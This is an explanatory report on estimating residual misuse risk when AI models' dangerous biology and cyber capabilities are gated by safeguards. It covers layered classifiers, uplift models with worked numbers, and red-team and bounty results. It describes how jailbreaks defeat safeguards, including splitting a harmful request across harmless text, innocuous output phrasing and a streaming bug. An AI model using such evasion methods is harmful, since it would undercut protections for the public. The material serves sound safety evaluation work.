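# Estimating residual misuse risk when an AI model's dangerous capabilities are gated instead of removed

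## Two ways to keep a dangerous capability from users

Much of what a large language model learns can serve more than one purpose. A model that can explain how a vaccine works, or find a flaw in a program, may also be able to help someone grow a pathogen or break into a network. A developer who wants to sell access to such a model without providing that help has two options. The developer can leave the ability in the model and put barriers between it and users, which makes it a *gated capability*. Or the developer can try to stop the ability from forming during training, or to remove it afterwards. The ability is then called a *removed capability*, even if the attempt failed.

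Anthropic's strongest models are a clear example of gating. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model. Fable has strong *safeguards* (measures that stop or slow misuse) for cybersecurity and biology, and anyone may use it. Mythos is available only to organisations that have applied and passed a check.

Gating only works if the developer controls the machine the model runs on. In a *hosted* release, the model runs on servers operated by the developer or a cloud partner, and users send requests through an app or a programming interface. The developer can inspect each request and place other software between the user and the model. In an *open-weight* release, the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone can then copy the model, run it without the surrounding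 software and retrain it. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) add in *Safety case template for frontier AI* that a developer cannot effectively take such a model offline, because copies will keep circulating.

### One request, layer by layer

A person with little laboratory training might ask a model why a culture of a dangerous virus keeps failing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), released with the model in September, describes the layers of a current hosted deployment in enough detail to trace that question through them.

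A fast *classifier*, an automated system separate from the main model, first sorts the conversation by topic. Only conversations related to biology, chemistry or cybersecurity go to a second, slower system that checks for misuse. This conversation is about a virus, so the second system will examine the model's answer.

The question then reaches the model, which has undergone *refusal training*. OpenAI trained Astra on synthetic examples and real traffic to decline requests that belong to dangerous workflows, and included attacks in the training to make it more resistant to them. Astra will most likely refuse the question if it is plainly worded. It scored 0.998 for safe responses on OpenAI's set of severe biology prompts and 0.970 on dual-use prompts, where the same answer could serve research or harm. Both scores are for the model's own responses, without the other layers.

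The person may find a wording that gets the model to begin answering. Activation classifiers monitor the patterns of numbers inside the network as it produces text. If those patterns suggest that harmful content is coming, the system stops sending text to the user while a separate check decides whether to resume. The second system, a model that OpenAI trained to reason about its safety policy, assigns the answer to a threat category and blocks it if that category is high-risk. It is stricter than refusal training, and OpenAI lists help with troubleshooting a respiratory virus experiment among the things it restricts. Stacking layers achieves little if one clever wording defeats them all, so OpenAI trains the biology refusals separately from the classifiers.

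A developer can have a weaker model answer a blocked request instead of refusing it. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it sent questions that triggered the model's classifiers to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8.

A user's attempt to get past the gate also leaves a record. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes offline monitoring, in which more powerful classifiers review conversations afterward. These classifiers perform better than real-time ones because no user is waiting for an answer, but they run too late to stop the conversation they review. OpenAI may send an account that reaches a risk threshold to deeper automated review and sometimes to a human reviewer. It can then apply a more conservative refusal boundary to that account, cut off its access to frontier biology or cyber capabilities, or ban it.

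Banning a user does little if they can quickly open another account. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that checks identities for this reason. A banned user then has trouble getting a second account and is likely to attract suspicion by trying.

The same question about the same virus could also come from a virologist. For such users, developers run *vetted access* programmes, in which they verify an institution and its purpose, then relax some of the blocks but continue monitoring. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that asked for a proof-of-concept exploit (code showing that an attacker could use a software flaw) under standard access. It completed 92% under Daybreak Blue, the programme for vetted defenders, which relaxed blocks on an ability the model already had.

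These layers also do not aim to keep every dangerous fact from every user. Anthropic says its 2025 safeguards were not designed to withhold the chemical formula of sarin, for example, although they often did. It reasons, as OpenAI does for biology, that serious weapons work takes a long time and needs repeated help with steps that fail, so a single answer that slips through does limited damage. That assumption seems weaker in cybersecurity, where one working exploit can matter a great deal, and OpenAI tracks isolated failures there if they enable a consequential step.

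These safeguards also block some legitimate requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, as a "safety margin" around the harmful ones. At launch, Fable 5 passed most biology and chemistry questions to the weaker model. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by August Anthropic had cut the biology blocks by about 85%, while still barring dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. Because the safeguards change, any risk estimate applies only to the settings in place on a particular date.

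### Taking the capability out

Removal changes the model itself. Developers first *pretrain* a model on a huge collection of text, from which it picks up most of its knowledge, and later train it to behave as an assistant. In the simplest form of *data filtering*, a classifier scores every document before pretraining, and the developer discards those on the dangerous subject.

Models can learn from short fragments of text, and removing every document that contains a dangerous fragment also discards a lot of harmless text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some basic French from short phrases scattered through English pages. They instead filter tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model processes one at a time, during pretraining. In one version, the dangerous token stays in the text,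 but the model isn't trained to predict it. In the other, a blank marker replaces the token, which hides its content completely but breaks up the sentence. They tested both versions on medical knowledge, a harmless stand-in, because they could not afford to train models large enough to show real dangerous capabilities.

In *unlearning*, the developer trains a pretrained model further to erase its dangerous knowledge while preserving the rest.

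What each approach does to the weights is the root of most later disagreements about risk:

- **Data filtering** changes what the weights come to encode, because the model never learns from the text that the filter caught. Whatever ability remains comes from text that the filter missed or from related subjects that the developer kept.
- **Unlearning** alters existing weights so as to disrupt the model's internal representations of the dangerous knowledge. Those representations do not sit in one separable place, and Rathi and Radford note that a few steps of further training can defeat current methods.
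- **Gating** leaves the underlying knowledge where it was. Refusal training does adjust the weights, but it mainly changes when the model uses what it knows, and classifiers, bans and identity checks do not touch the weights at all.

A developer can combine the two approaches, and most leading laboratories already do some basic filtering, according to Rathi and Radford. But the results for Astra under vetted access show that this filtering may not have removed the capabilities that worry the laboratories most.

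### Jailbreaks and red teams

A *jailbreak*, also called a bypass, is a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards. Jailbreaks differ greatly in how much they unlock. Anthropic considers a jailbreak minor if it only unlocks requests in the safety margin, which are very unlikely to be harmful. A *narrow jailbreak* unlocks one specific behaviour and little else. A *universal jailbreak* is reusable and works on most harmful requests in a domain, so an attacker can use it for one harmful request after another. These categories became politically important in June 2026, when a reported jailbreak led the US government to restrict access to Fable 5.

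The definition of a "universal" jailbreak varies between documents. Clymer and colleagues require a technique that is automatic, or trivial for a person to carry out, and that turns any question into one that gets the same answer as unrestricted access would. In a May 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic described "highly effective universal jailbreaks" as those that extract detailed and accurate information for the majority of questions in a domain. A technique that produced full answers to 60% of the questions would meet Anthropic's description but not Clymer and colleagues' stricter definition. A statement that testers found no universal jailbreak is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition they used.

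A jailbreak can also succeed but be of little use. Anthropic found that some jailbreaks make the model's answers considerably worse, and argued that these jailbreaks are unlikely to help an attacker much.

The *red team* looks for jailbreaks on the developer's behalf. Its members may be employees, contractors or outside researchers working for a reward. They compare their results with those of the *pre-mitigation model*, often called "helpful-only" by developers, which is the same model without safeguards and answers every request as well as it can. The version with safeguards is the *post-mitigation model*.

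### The inability argument

For several years the quality of safeguards was secondary, because developers could argue that their models had little dangerous capability to guard. Goemans and colleagues call this an argument from inability: "the system is not capable of X, even absent any safeguards". They wrote that developers largely relied on this argument at the end of 2024, sometimes without saying so.

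In their template for cyberattacks, the developer lists the ways the model might help an attacker and concentrates on the easiest, such as helping a technical non-expert find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. Experts choose test tasks that stand in for that work, and the developer measures the model's performance on them. If the model cannot lift the non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice, more demanding scenarios are unlikely to be a serious concern. The argument's great advantage is that it holds even if the model is jailbroken, since an attacker who gets past the safeguards gains nothing from a model that cannot help.

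In May 2025, Anthropic could no longer make this argument for its new model, Claude Opus 4. The threshold in its policy was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not concluded that Opus 4 crossed this threshold, but it could no longer rule that out, so it switched on stronger safeguards as a precaution. The argument fails without a clear negative result, and tests become harder to interpret as a model nears the threshold.

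The same thing happened at a higher level in 2026. In August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in a new model, and in September it released Astra to the public as a model that had them. In one of OpenAI's tests, Astra attacked a widely used browser with no expert guidance. It found several unknown flaws and built a working attack in 29 hours. The build it attacked turned out to lack some protections, and Astra needed 12 more hours to adapt the attack to the official release. After a result like that, a developer can't argue that a model is safe because it lacks the capability.

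Developers can still argue from inability where models lack a dangerous capability. OpenAI's highest biology threshold concerns help for experts pursuing a novel pathogen, and Astra scored below the provisional marks on all four current tests for it. In one test, the model must predict which bat coronaviruses can enter the cells of which mammals. The released model scored 0.42 and a helpful-only version scored 0.45. The mark is 0.75, which OpenAI set with the help of 14 outside experts and describes as difficult to determine. The case for releasing Astra therefore rests on safeguards for cybersecurity and for help to novices in biology, and on the model's inability to help with the most advanced biology.

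Clymer and colleagues assume that the model gives meaningful help before mitigation, so the developer can't argue that it is incapable. They ask the developer to show instead that safeguards reduce the actual risk to that of a less capable model without safeguards. Showing this requires a quantitative "uplift model" and knowledge of how the system performs both when the gate blocks the dangerous capability and when it doesn't.

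### Testing with and without the safeguards

*Mind the Mitigation Gap*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI in early 2025, argues for reporting both kinds of evaluation. A pre-mitigation test indicates how much harm could result if someone defeats the safeguards or steals the weights. A post-mitigation test, which should include deliberate attacks, indicates how well the safeguards hold. Without the pre-mitigation result, readers cannot tell how much depends on the safeguards. A low pre-mitigation score published alone does not show whether the safeguards would cope with the company's next model. At the time, most companies reported only one of the two.

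FAR.AI illustrated this with two OpenAI models of that period, GPT-4o and o1. Both correctly answered 70–75% of a set of chemistry questions that stood in for dangerous knowledge but were mild enough not to set off filters. When FAR.AI rewrote the questions as openly dangerous requests, GPT-4o complied with half of them and o1 with fewer than 15%. FAR.AI acknowledged that its cut-offs for calling a model safe were arbitrary, but the comparison does not depend on them, because the two models had about the same knowledge and differed widely in how readily they gave it out.

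Reporting has improved since. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* labels which benchmark scores come from models without safeguards, and OpenAI gives results for helpful-only versions of Astra. One of OpenAI's results shows how refusals can hide a capability. On 156 questions about errors in laboratory procedures, Astra scored 48.44%, or 63.46% after an adjustment for refusals. Both scores are above the 80th percentile of human experts (36.4%), but the difference between them comes from the safeguard and would disappear for anyone who got past it.

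Pre-mitigation scores are not a reliable upper bound on capability either. On a test of protein function, the helpful-only version of Astra scored 0.35, while the ordinary version scored 0.40. OpenAI reported the higher score.

A reasonable argument against publishing everything is that some details could help attackers. OpenAI keeps a fuller safeguards report internal for this reason, and it shows its weapons scenarios only to selected outside parties. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* allows for some secrecy. It recommends that companies at least disclose whether a model exceeds a dangerous-capability threshold they set in advance, and let government institutes test the pre-mitigation model under strict security.

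## Defining residual risk and calculating it

Residual risk is the uplift that remains once the safeguards are in place. It equals the harm expected in a year in which the model is on sale behind its safeguards, minus the harm expected in the same year if the developer had never released it. Both figures are averages over possible outcomes, so a rare catastrophe counts in proportion to its probability. The unit can be deaths, dollars or any other measure of damage.

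*Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that before safeguard tests can be used to estimate residual risk, someone must decide how to measure a safeguard's strength and what value on that measure corresponds to a given level of risk.

Red teams most often report the *attack success rate*, the share of harmful requests, or of attempts, on which an attack gets a harmful answer. At a rate of 5% per attempt, someone who made 20 attempts would have a 64% chance of getting through at least once if the attempts were independent. The resulting harm depends on how many people try, how long each attempt takes them and how much one answer helps them.

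Capability is a different quantity again. A model's pre-mitigation score stays the same when the developer improves its classifiers, but residual risk should fall.

Total misuse is too broad a measure because it includes harm that would have happened anyway. A trained virologist who tricks a model into giving him a protocol he already has in his notebook has misused the model, but he is no more dangerous than before.

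Other papers define "uplift" differently. In AI evaluation, it most commonly means a change in what people can do when they have access to AI, according to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026). For cyberattacks, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) defines "efficacy uplift" as the chance of a successful attack with AI divided by the chance without it. A ratio of three could describe a rise from one in a million to three in a million, or from 10% to 30%. Calculating the expected harm from either increase also requires the number of attacks and the damage each one does.

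### The uplift model

Clymer and colleagues supply those missing pieces. They consider novices, people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who pursue one particular route to large-scale harm. Safeguards protect the public by costing these people time, since many of them will give up before they succeed. The calculation needs seven inputs:

- *a*, the number of attempts per year. An attempt counts if the person spends more than two weeks on it.
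- *D*, the expected damage from each successful attempt.
- *T*, the time an attacker invests before stopping. It varies between people, so it is a distribution, with density f(t).
- *N(t)*, the chance that someone who invests time t succeeds when no AI model is available.
- *P(t)*, the same chance when the pre-mitigation model is available.
- *Q*, the number of hazardous requests an attacker makes per day when the model answers everything.
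- *E(r)*, the total time an attacker spends evading safeguards to get r requests answered.

Experts on the threat estimate the first four quantities, using capability tests to help with P(t) and Q. Only E(r), the effort needed to evade the safeguards, comes from the red team, whose members are timed as they try to get a set of harmful requests answered.

Write S(t) for the chance of success with the safeguarded model. The annual harm in each world is then:

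Harm without the model = a × D × ∫ N(t) f(t) dt

Harm with the safeguarded model = a × D × ∫ S(t) f(t) dt

The integrals average the chance of success over attackers who stop at different times. Residual risk is the second line minus the first.

The paper's formula for harm without the model has P(t) where N(t) belongs. This looks like a misprint, because the paper lists the no-model curve as a separate input and describes this step as the risk if the assistant is not deployed. As printed, the formula would subtract the harm from an unguarded model, so any safeguard that slowed attackers down would give a negative residual risk.

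S(t) is the one curve that nobody estimates directly. Clymer and colleagues obtain it by stretching the pre-mitigation curve:

S(r/Q + E(r)) = P(r/Q)

An attacker who needs r answers would take r/Q days to get them from the unguarded model. With safeguards, the same attacker takes r/Q + E(r) days, where E(r) is the number of days lost to evasion, and then has the same chance of success. The chance of success after t days with safeguards is therefore the value of the pre-mitigation curve at t − E(r) days, where r is the number of answers the attacker has by day t.

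### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that 20 people a year attempt an attack, that each success causes 1,000 units of damage, and that every attacker stops after 100 days. Without the model, 1% of them succeed. With the pre-mitigation model, the chance of success after t days is t/2000, or 5% at 100 days. An unobstructed attacker makes ten hazardous requests a day.

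| Situation | Days of useful work | Chance of success | Annual harm | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | – | 1% | 200 | – |
| Model without safeguards | 100 | 5% | 1,000 | 800 |
| Safeguards double the time per request | 50 | 2.5% | 500 | 300 |
| Universal jailbreak that costs 10 days once | 90 | 4.5% | 900 | 700 |

If safeguards double the time per request, an attacker with 100 days spends half of them on evasion and gets 50 days of useful work. If a universal jailbreak takes ten days to find and then works every time, the attacker has 90 days left for useful work.

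A delay that recurs with every request protects far more than a one-time delay. At ten requests in an eight-hour day, each request takes 48 minutes. If safeguards add another 48 minutes to each request, then over a 100-day effort they prevent as much harm as a single obstacle that takes 50 days to overcome. The difference grows with longer efforts. Someone who continues for 200 days still loses half that time to the recurring delay, but only 5% to a jailbreak that takes ten days. A universal jailbreak is dangerous because it replaces the recurring delay with a one-time delay.

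The stretched curve can also give an absurd result. Suppose the safeguards made each request take ten times as long. The attacker would get ten days of useful work and a 0.5% chance of success. Annual harm would be 100, half of what it would be with no model, so the equation implies that releasing the model would make the world safer. That could only be true if attackers kept struggling with the safeguards when they would do better with a search engine and a textbook.

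To fix this, S(t) should be the larger of the stretched curve and N(t), a floor that Clymer and colleagues' equations lack. In the example, the floor takes effect once safeguards slow the attacker fivefold, and stronger safeguards have no further benefit. The floor slightly overestimates risk, because someone who wastes a month on failed jailbreaks has less time left for other methods.

With a floor in place, calculating residual risk from the average evasion time can give a misleading result. Suppose half of the attackers would find a universal jailbreak in 10 days and the other half would need 150. The quick half succeed 4.5% of the time and the rest 1%, so annual harm is 550 and the residual risk is 350. Using the average of 80 days would instead give every attacker 20 days of useful work, a 1% chance of success and no uplift. The developer therefore needs to know how evasion times are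 spread across attackers, which is why E(r) is a random variable in the original model.

### Testing the six assumptions

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the calculation. They admit that some are false, but say that a developer can make all of them conservative, so that any error would overstate the risk. Some of the assumptions need more care than this claim suggests.

One assumption is that nobody succeeds in less than two weeks. This is plausible for someone learning to grow a virus, but much less plausible for hacking, where GPT-6 Astra needed 29 hours to build a working attack on a browser. Clymer and colleagues leave threats this fast as an open problem.

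They also assume a fixed number of attempts, spread evenly over the year, but people may be more willing to try an attack once it gets easier. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) models lone attackers who engineer a virus to start an epidemic. It doubles the share of science and engineering graduates who would try in a given year if AI greatly improved their chances. If only these graduates' success rate in the laboratory rises, to 10%, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year. If instead only the share who try rises, to one in a million, expected deaths stay below 33,000. Because the two effects multiply, both changes together give more than 100,000.

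If releasing the model changes the number of attempts, the calculation needs separate counts with and without the model. Suppose that in the worked example, with safeguards that double the time per request, the release raises attempts from 20 to 30. Harm with the model is then 750 and the residual risk is 550. Using 30 attempts in both cases would lower the estimate to 450, even though the higher count seems cautious, because it also raises the baseline harm from 200 to 300.

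People who attempt attacks because AI helps them may be less competent than existing attackers. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which estimates losses from AI-enabled cyberattacks in dollars, assumes that AI draws lower-skilled people toward the most difficult kinds of intrusion and that most of them fail. It therefore assigns their attempts a lower success rate than those of existing attackers. It models the number of extra attempts as a fraction of the current number, but warns that attack volume may come to depend on what AI can do rather than on how many attackers there are.

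The calculation also assumes that attempts are independent. Correlation alone would not change expected harm, which is a sum over attempts, but it would make harm vary more from year to year. Expected harm does change when attackers share methods. Once someone posts a universal jailbreak online, everyone who reads the post can evade the safeguards with little effort, so times measured on red-teamers working alone will overstate how long evasion takes.

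In the model, AI affects risk only by changing how long success takes, but real assistance could also make a successful attack worse. Righetti considers a scenario in which AI helps to discover dangerous new viruses, as well as helping with laboratory work and planning. The annual chance of an epidemic rises only from 1.05% to 1.3%, but expected deaths rise from 14,000 to 52,000, mainly because the epidemics are deadlier. So *D*, like the number of attempts, may need a different value in each world.

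The stretched curve also depends on attackers making the same requests in the same order as they would without safeguards. Real attackers can skip a blocked question, ask another model or look the answer up. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), novices attempted the laboratory steps for making a virus, and even participants with AI named YouTube as their most helpful resource. An attacker who combines the model's remaining answers with other sources could do better than either the stretched curve or the no-model curve, so a floor does not fully correct this error.

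The last assumption is that attackers make a fixed number of requests a day and would gain little from making more. Participants in Hong and colleagues' study averaged 23 prompts a day, and those who sent more were not clearly more successful at growing cells, though the estimate is imprecise. The assumption looks weak for hacking, where software can send requests around the clock.

Clymer and colleagues advise setting the number of requests, Q, at an upper bound, to be cautious. That makes sense when estimating how many answers an attacker can extract before the developer closes a jailbreak. In the equation that stretches the success curve, however, the cautious choice is a low Q. A higher Q lowers the estimated risk because the attacker must spend time on evasion more often to make the same progress. In the example, where each evasion takes a tenth of a day, annual harm is 667 at five requests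 a day, 500 at ten and 333 at 20.

### Estimating the inputs

No lone attacker has deliberately caused an epidemic, so most inputs to estimates of biological risk come from *expert elicitation*, the structured collection of numerical judgements from specialists. Righetti combines these judgements with case studies of past terrorists and statistics on education and wealth. The model multiplies the number of people with the relevant education and money by the share who would try, their chances of success in the laboratory and in the field, the chance that an attack starts an epidemic, and the deaths that would follow.

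Some of these estimates correspond closely to the inputs of the uplift model. For *T*, Righetti estimates that about 32% of attackers willing to spend a month would continue for three months, and about 8% (range 2% to 30%) for a year. For *N(t)*, the median respondent in a forecasting survey gave a science or engineering graduate a 0.8% chance of making an influenza virus after three months' work, 3.5% after six months and 7% after a year. Combining the survey's answers on persistence and success, Righetti finds that 63% of these graduates' expected successes would come from people who keep going for at least a year. A one-time delay of ten days is less than 3% of a year, so it least hinders the attackers who account for most of the risk.

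Righetti then estimates the risk from a future model that enables an additional 10% of such graduates to make influenza virus and helps them plan an attack. The annual chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker rises from 0.15% to 1.05%, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. This estimate assumes the model has no safeguards, so the additional 12,000 expected deaths a year are what safeguards would have to reduce.

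*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 46 experts and 22 *superforecasters*, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. One of the questions was how far safeguards might reduce the risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises the answers. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. That estimate rose to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, and fell back to 0.4% with a package of countermeasures.

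Subtracting the 0.3% baseline from these forecasts gives an uplift of 0.95 percentage points without countermeasures and 0.1 with them. The residual risk is more than 0.1 points, because some of the countermeasures would also reduce the risk in a world without AI, which puts the proper baseline below 0.3%. The package included protecting models against jailbreaks, keeping the leading models' weights private, and requiring DNA-synthesis companies to screen customers and orders, and screening would help even without AI. The experts also misjudged the pace of AI. Most expected it to take until after 2030 for a model to match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments, but OpenAI's o3 did so by April 2025.

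Trials with human participants can replace some of this judgement with measurement. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to work with the internet alone or with the internet and leading AI models whose safety classifiers were switched off. The trial therefore compares N(t) with something close to P(t). The participants had eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory, with no one to guide them. Four of the 77 with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). But people with AI succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner on average, the kind of time saving the uplift model describes.

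The trial had so few completions that the uplift is very uncertain. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI multiplied the chance of completing the core sequence by 1.32, with a 95% interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The success rate without AI was 6.6%, so AI could plausibly have lowered it by about 2 percentage points or raised it by as much as about 9. Each point corresponds to 200 units of annual harm in the worked example, so an unguarded model could plausibly have an effect anywhere from about 400 units less harm to 1,800 more.

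The effect was much larger on computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They worked on written and coding problems, spending up to 13 hours on the longest. Although the models' safeguards were on, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting dual-use information, so for questions of this kind, evading the safeguards took most of them almost no effort.

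The two results are compatible because answering questions about an experiment and carrying it out take different skills. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) advises against comparing such estimates directly and recommends separate measurements for finding information, planning, troubleshooting, physical work and recovery from failure. Both trials used models from 2025, and P(t) needs a new estimate for each new model.

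The inputs also differ between kinds of attacker. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* notes that insiders can bypass verification and monitoring, so measuring the effort outsiders need to evade safeguards would overestimate the effort insiders need. The paper also suggests that states would gain less in relative terms because they are already capable, although a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms. For cyberattacks, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* finds no strong correlation between attackers' existing capability and how much AI multiplies their chance of success. A calculation that covers only novices may therefore miss a substantial part of the risk.

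*Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (Mahato, 2026) defines a similar-sounding measure, also called safeguard-conditioned uplift, as the change in four benchmark results between a reference form of access and access through a given set of safeguards. It does not estimate expected harm. The four results are accuracy on ordinary biology questions, accuracy on hazardous ones, the share of legitimate questions on which the system intervenes, and *selectivity*, which is how much more often the system intervenes on dual-use prompts than on matched harmless ones.

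The method is mainly useful for showing which layer is responsible for a system's selectivity. When Mahato added two outside filters to Claude Opus 4.5, the provider's own refusals already accounted for a gap of 55.3 percentage points. One filter changed the gap by –4.3 points and the other by 0.0, so both combinations looked highly selective because of the provider's refusals. The provider had stopped all 47 dual-use prompts before they reached a filter, so the test could not show how the filters would handle prompts that got past the provider, such as those from an attacker with a jailbreak for the first layer.

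Mahato also shows why a refusal rate is a poor substitute for residual risk. The rate can look good because the system blocks nearly everything. On 104 new pairs of questions, the two combinations intervened on 40.4% and 29.8% of the harmless questions, both above the 20% limit. A refusal rate also doesn't measure how much useful information remains in an answer that the system edits instead of refusing. Mahato tried automated graders to measure this, but none met the required standard. Mahato does not claim to have measured a reduction in biological risk and did not time attackers, so the study doesn't provide E(r) either.

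Uncertainty grows as these inputs are multiplied. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed Righetti's model and gave their own ranges. The typical range spanned a factor of about 10 for the number of people capable of making a virus, 100 for the annual chance of an epidemic and 1,000 for expected deaths. The reviewers had read Righetti's draft estimates first, which may have made their answers more similar.

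Comparisons between safeguards can still be reliable despite much of this uncertainty. If *a* and *D* are the same with and without the safeguards, they cancel out when calculating the share of uplift that remains. In the worked example, doubling the time per request leaves 37.5% of the unguarded uplift and the ten-day jailbreak leaves 87.5%, whether there are 20 attempts a year or 2,000. But a claim that residual risk stays below a fixed number of deaths does depend on *a* and *D*, and a thousandfold range in expected deaths could put the same model well above or well below the limit.

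## Measuring how hard the safeguards are to get past

In the uplift model, the red team is supposed to estimate E(r), the time an attacker loses to evasion. Published red-team results usually report the share of attacks that worked, the hours an expert needed, the dollars a search cost or the computing it used instead. Each of these captures only part of E(r).

### The share of attacks that succeed

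Attack success rate is easy to measure, but it ignores how much effort an attack takes. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two models asked to write a defamatory article. One complies immediately, while the other refuses nine times and complies on the tenth attempt. If the test allows ten attempts, both models score 100%.

The rate also depends on which attacks the testers chose. A fixed set of attacks measures how well a defence blocks existing jailbreaks, but a real attacker will try something else when those fail. Ehghaghi and colleagues cite earlier work in which attackers adapted their methods to each of 12 recent defences and got past them more than 90% of the time. The original evaluations of those defences had reported failure rates near zero.

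Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a model guarded by two classifiers, one that checks what the user sends and another that checks the model's answer as it appears. A language model wrote the training examples from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content. In automated tests with jailbreaks kept out of the training data, the guarded model refused more than 95% of attempts, compared with 14% without the classifiers. The classifiers raised the share of ordinary traffic refused by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%.

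Anthropic invited 405 people to a bounty programme and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Participants had to get answers to ten harmful questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417). Nobody got all ten answered with even half the detail an unrestricted model would give, and nobody got more than six answered with a level of detail similar to that model's.

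The two results come from different systems, so together they don't show that one system withstood thousands of hours of attack and hardly bothered ordinary users. The bounty participants attacked an early prototype that refused far more harmless requests than the later version. The 0.38 figure is for the later version.

The bounty also revealed a fault that testing the classifiers alone would have missed. One participant's apparent universal jailbreak came from an error in the surrounding software, which let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer.

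### Finds per thousand attempts

A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reported in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that further testing had broken the 2025 design. Some attackers scattered a harmful request across harmless text. Others got the model to answer in terms that looked innocent to a classifier that saw only the output. Anthropic responded with an "exchange" classifier, which evaluates the answer together with the question. The company then reduced the compute required by having a lightweight classifier screen every exchange and pass only suspicious ones to a better classifier. In the production version, the lightweight classifier is a *probe*, a simple calculation on the model's internal activity that takes almost no compute to run.

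Red-teamers attacked all four designs, this time with eight target questions. A question counted as answered if the response met at least half as many grading criteria as an unguarded model's response. An attack that got answers to more than five of the eight counted as a "high-risk vulnerability".

| System | Queries by red-teamers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per thousand queries | Attacks that answered all eight | Share of production traffic refused |
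|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 4 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 1 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0 | 0.036% |
| Production | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0 | 0.050% |

The rate of discovery falls with each design, but the counts are too small to rank the designs with much confidence. If the production system were exactly as easy to break as the two-stage one, testers would find an average of 1.7 high-risk vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, and they would find one or none about 48% of the time. Even at the last generation's rate, they would find one or none about 12% of the time. Anthropic also changed the questions, the bounty rules and the guarded model between some of the tests. There is much firmer evidence that the production system needs less computing, about a fortieth of what the single exchange classifier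 uses.

A rate per query also has a weakness because it counts all queries equally. The production system's red-teamers worked an estimated 1,736 hours, averaging one query every 32 seconds. Many of those queries were probably small variations on the same idea. Adding many unskilled participants would lower the rate without making the system safer.

A finding of "no universal jailbreak" also depends on the threshold for calling a jailbreak universal. The one high-risk vulnerability in the production system got the model to answer at least six of the eight questions, but not all eight. It would count as a universal jailbreak under a definition that requires only a majority. Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that experts working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, using substantial effort and automated tools. The zero in the table for that system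 therefore applies only to the bounty's participants and budget.

### Hours of expert work

The time a skilled person needs to find a universal jailbreak is closer to the input the uplift model requires. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading models released six months apart. An expert red-teamer found a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in both. This took about 10 minutes on the older model, because a public attack still worked, and more than seven hours on the newer one, which required a new attack. The institute has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested.

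Biological misuse is one of the areas that developers defend most heavily. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, Davies (2025) describes one model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological requests and about 10 minutes for other harmful ones. Recent models from different providers took between about 30 minutes and about five hours. A single jailbreak time for a model is therefore of little use without the subject of the requests.

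These times won't necessarily rise as models become more intelligent. In a public competition that the institute ran with the security company Gray Swan, models' scores on a standard science test explained only about 10% of the variation in their resistance to attack. The institute attributes the gains to deliberate spending on defences, such as separate classifiers.

Davies calls time to jailbreak a "pretty rough metric". The times come from one team, which starts each test with everything it learned from the previous ones. The team's methods improve as the defences do, so two systems that each took seven hours to jailbreak, a year apart, may differ quite a lot in strength. Luck also affects the result when each model has only one recorded time. The UK AI Security Institute expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts, and warns that a model's compliance may not indicate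 risk, because the answers might be wrong or too technical for a novice to use.

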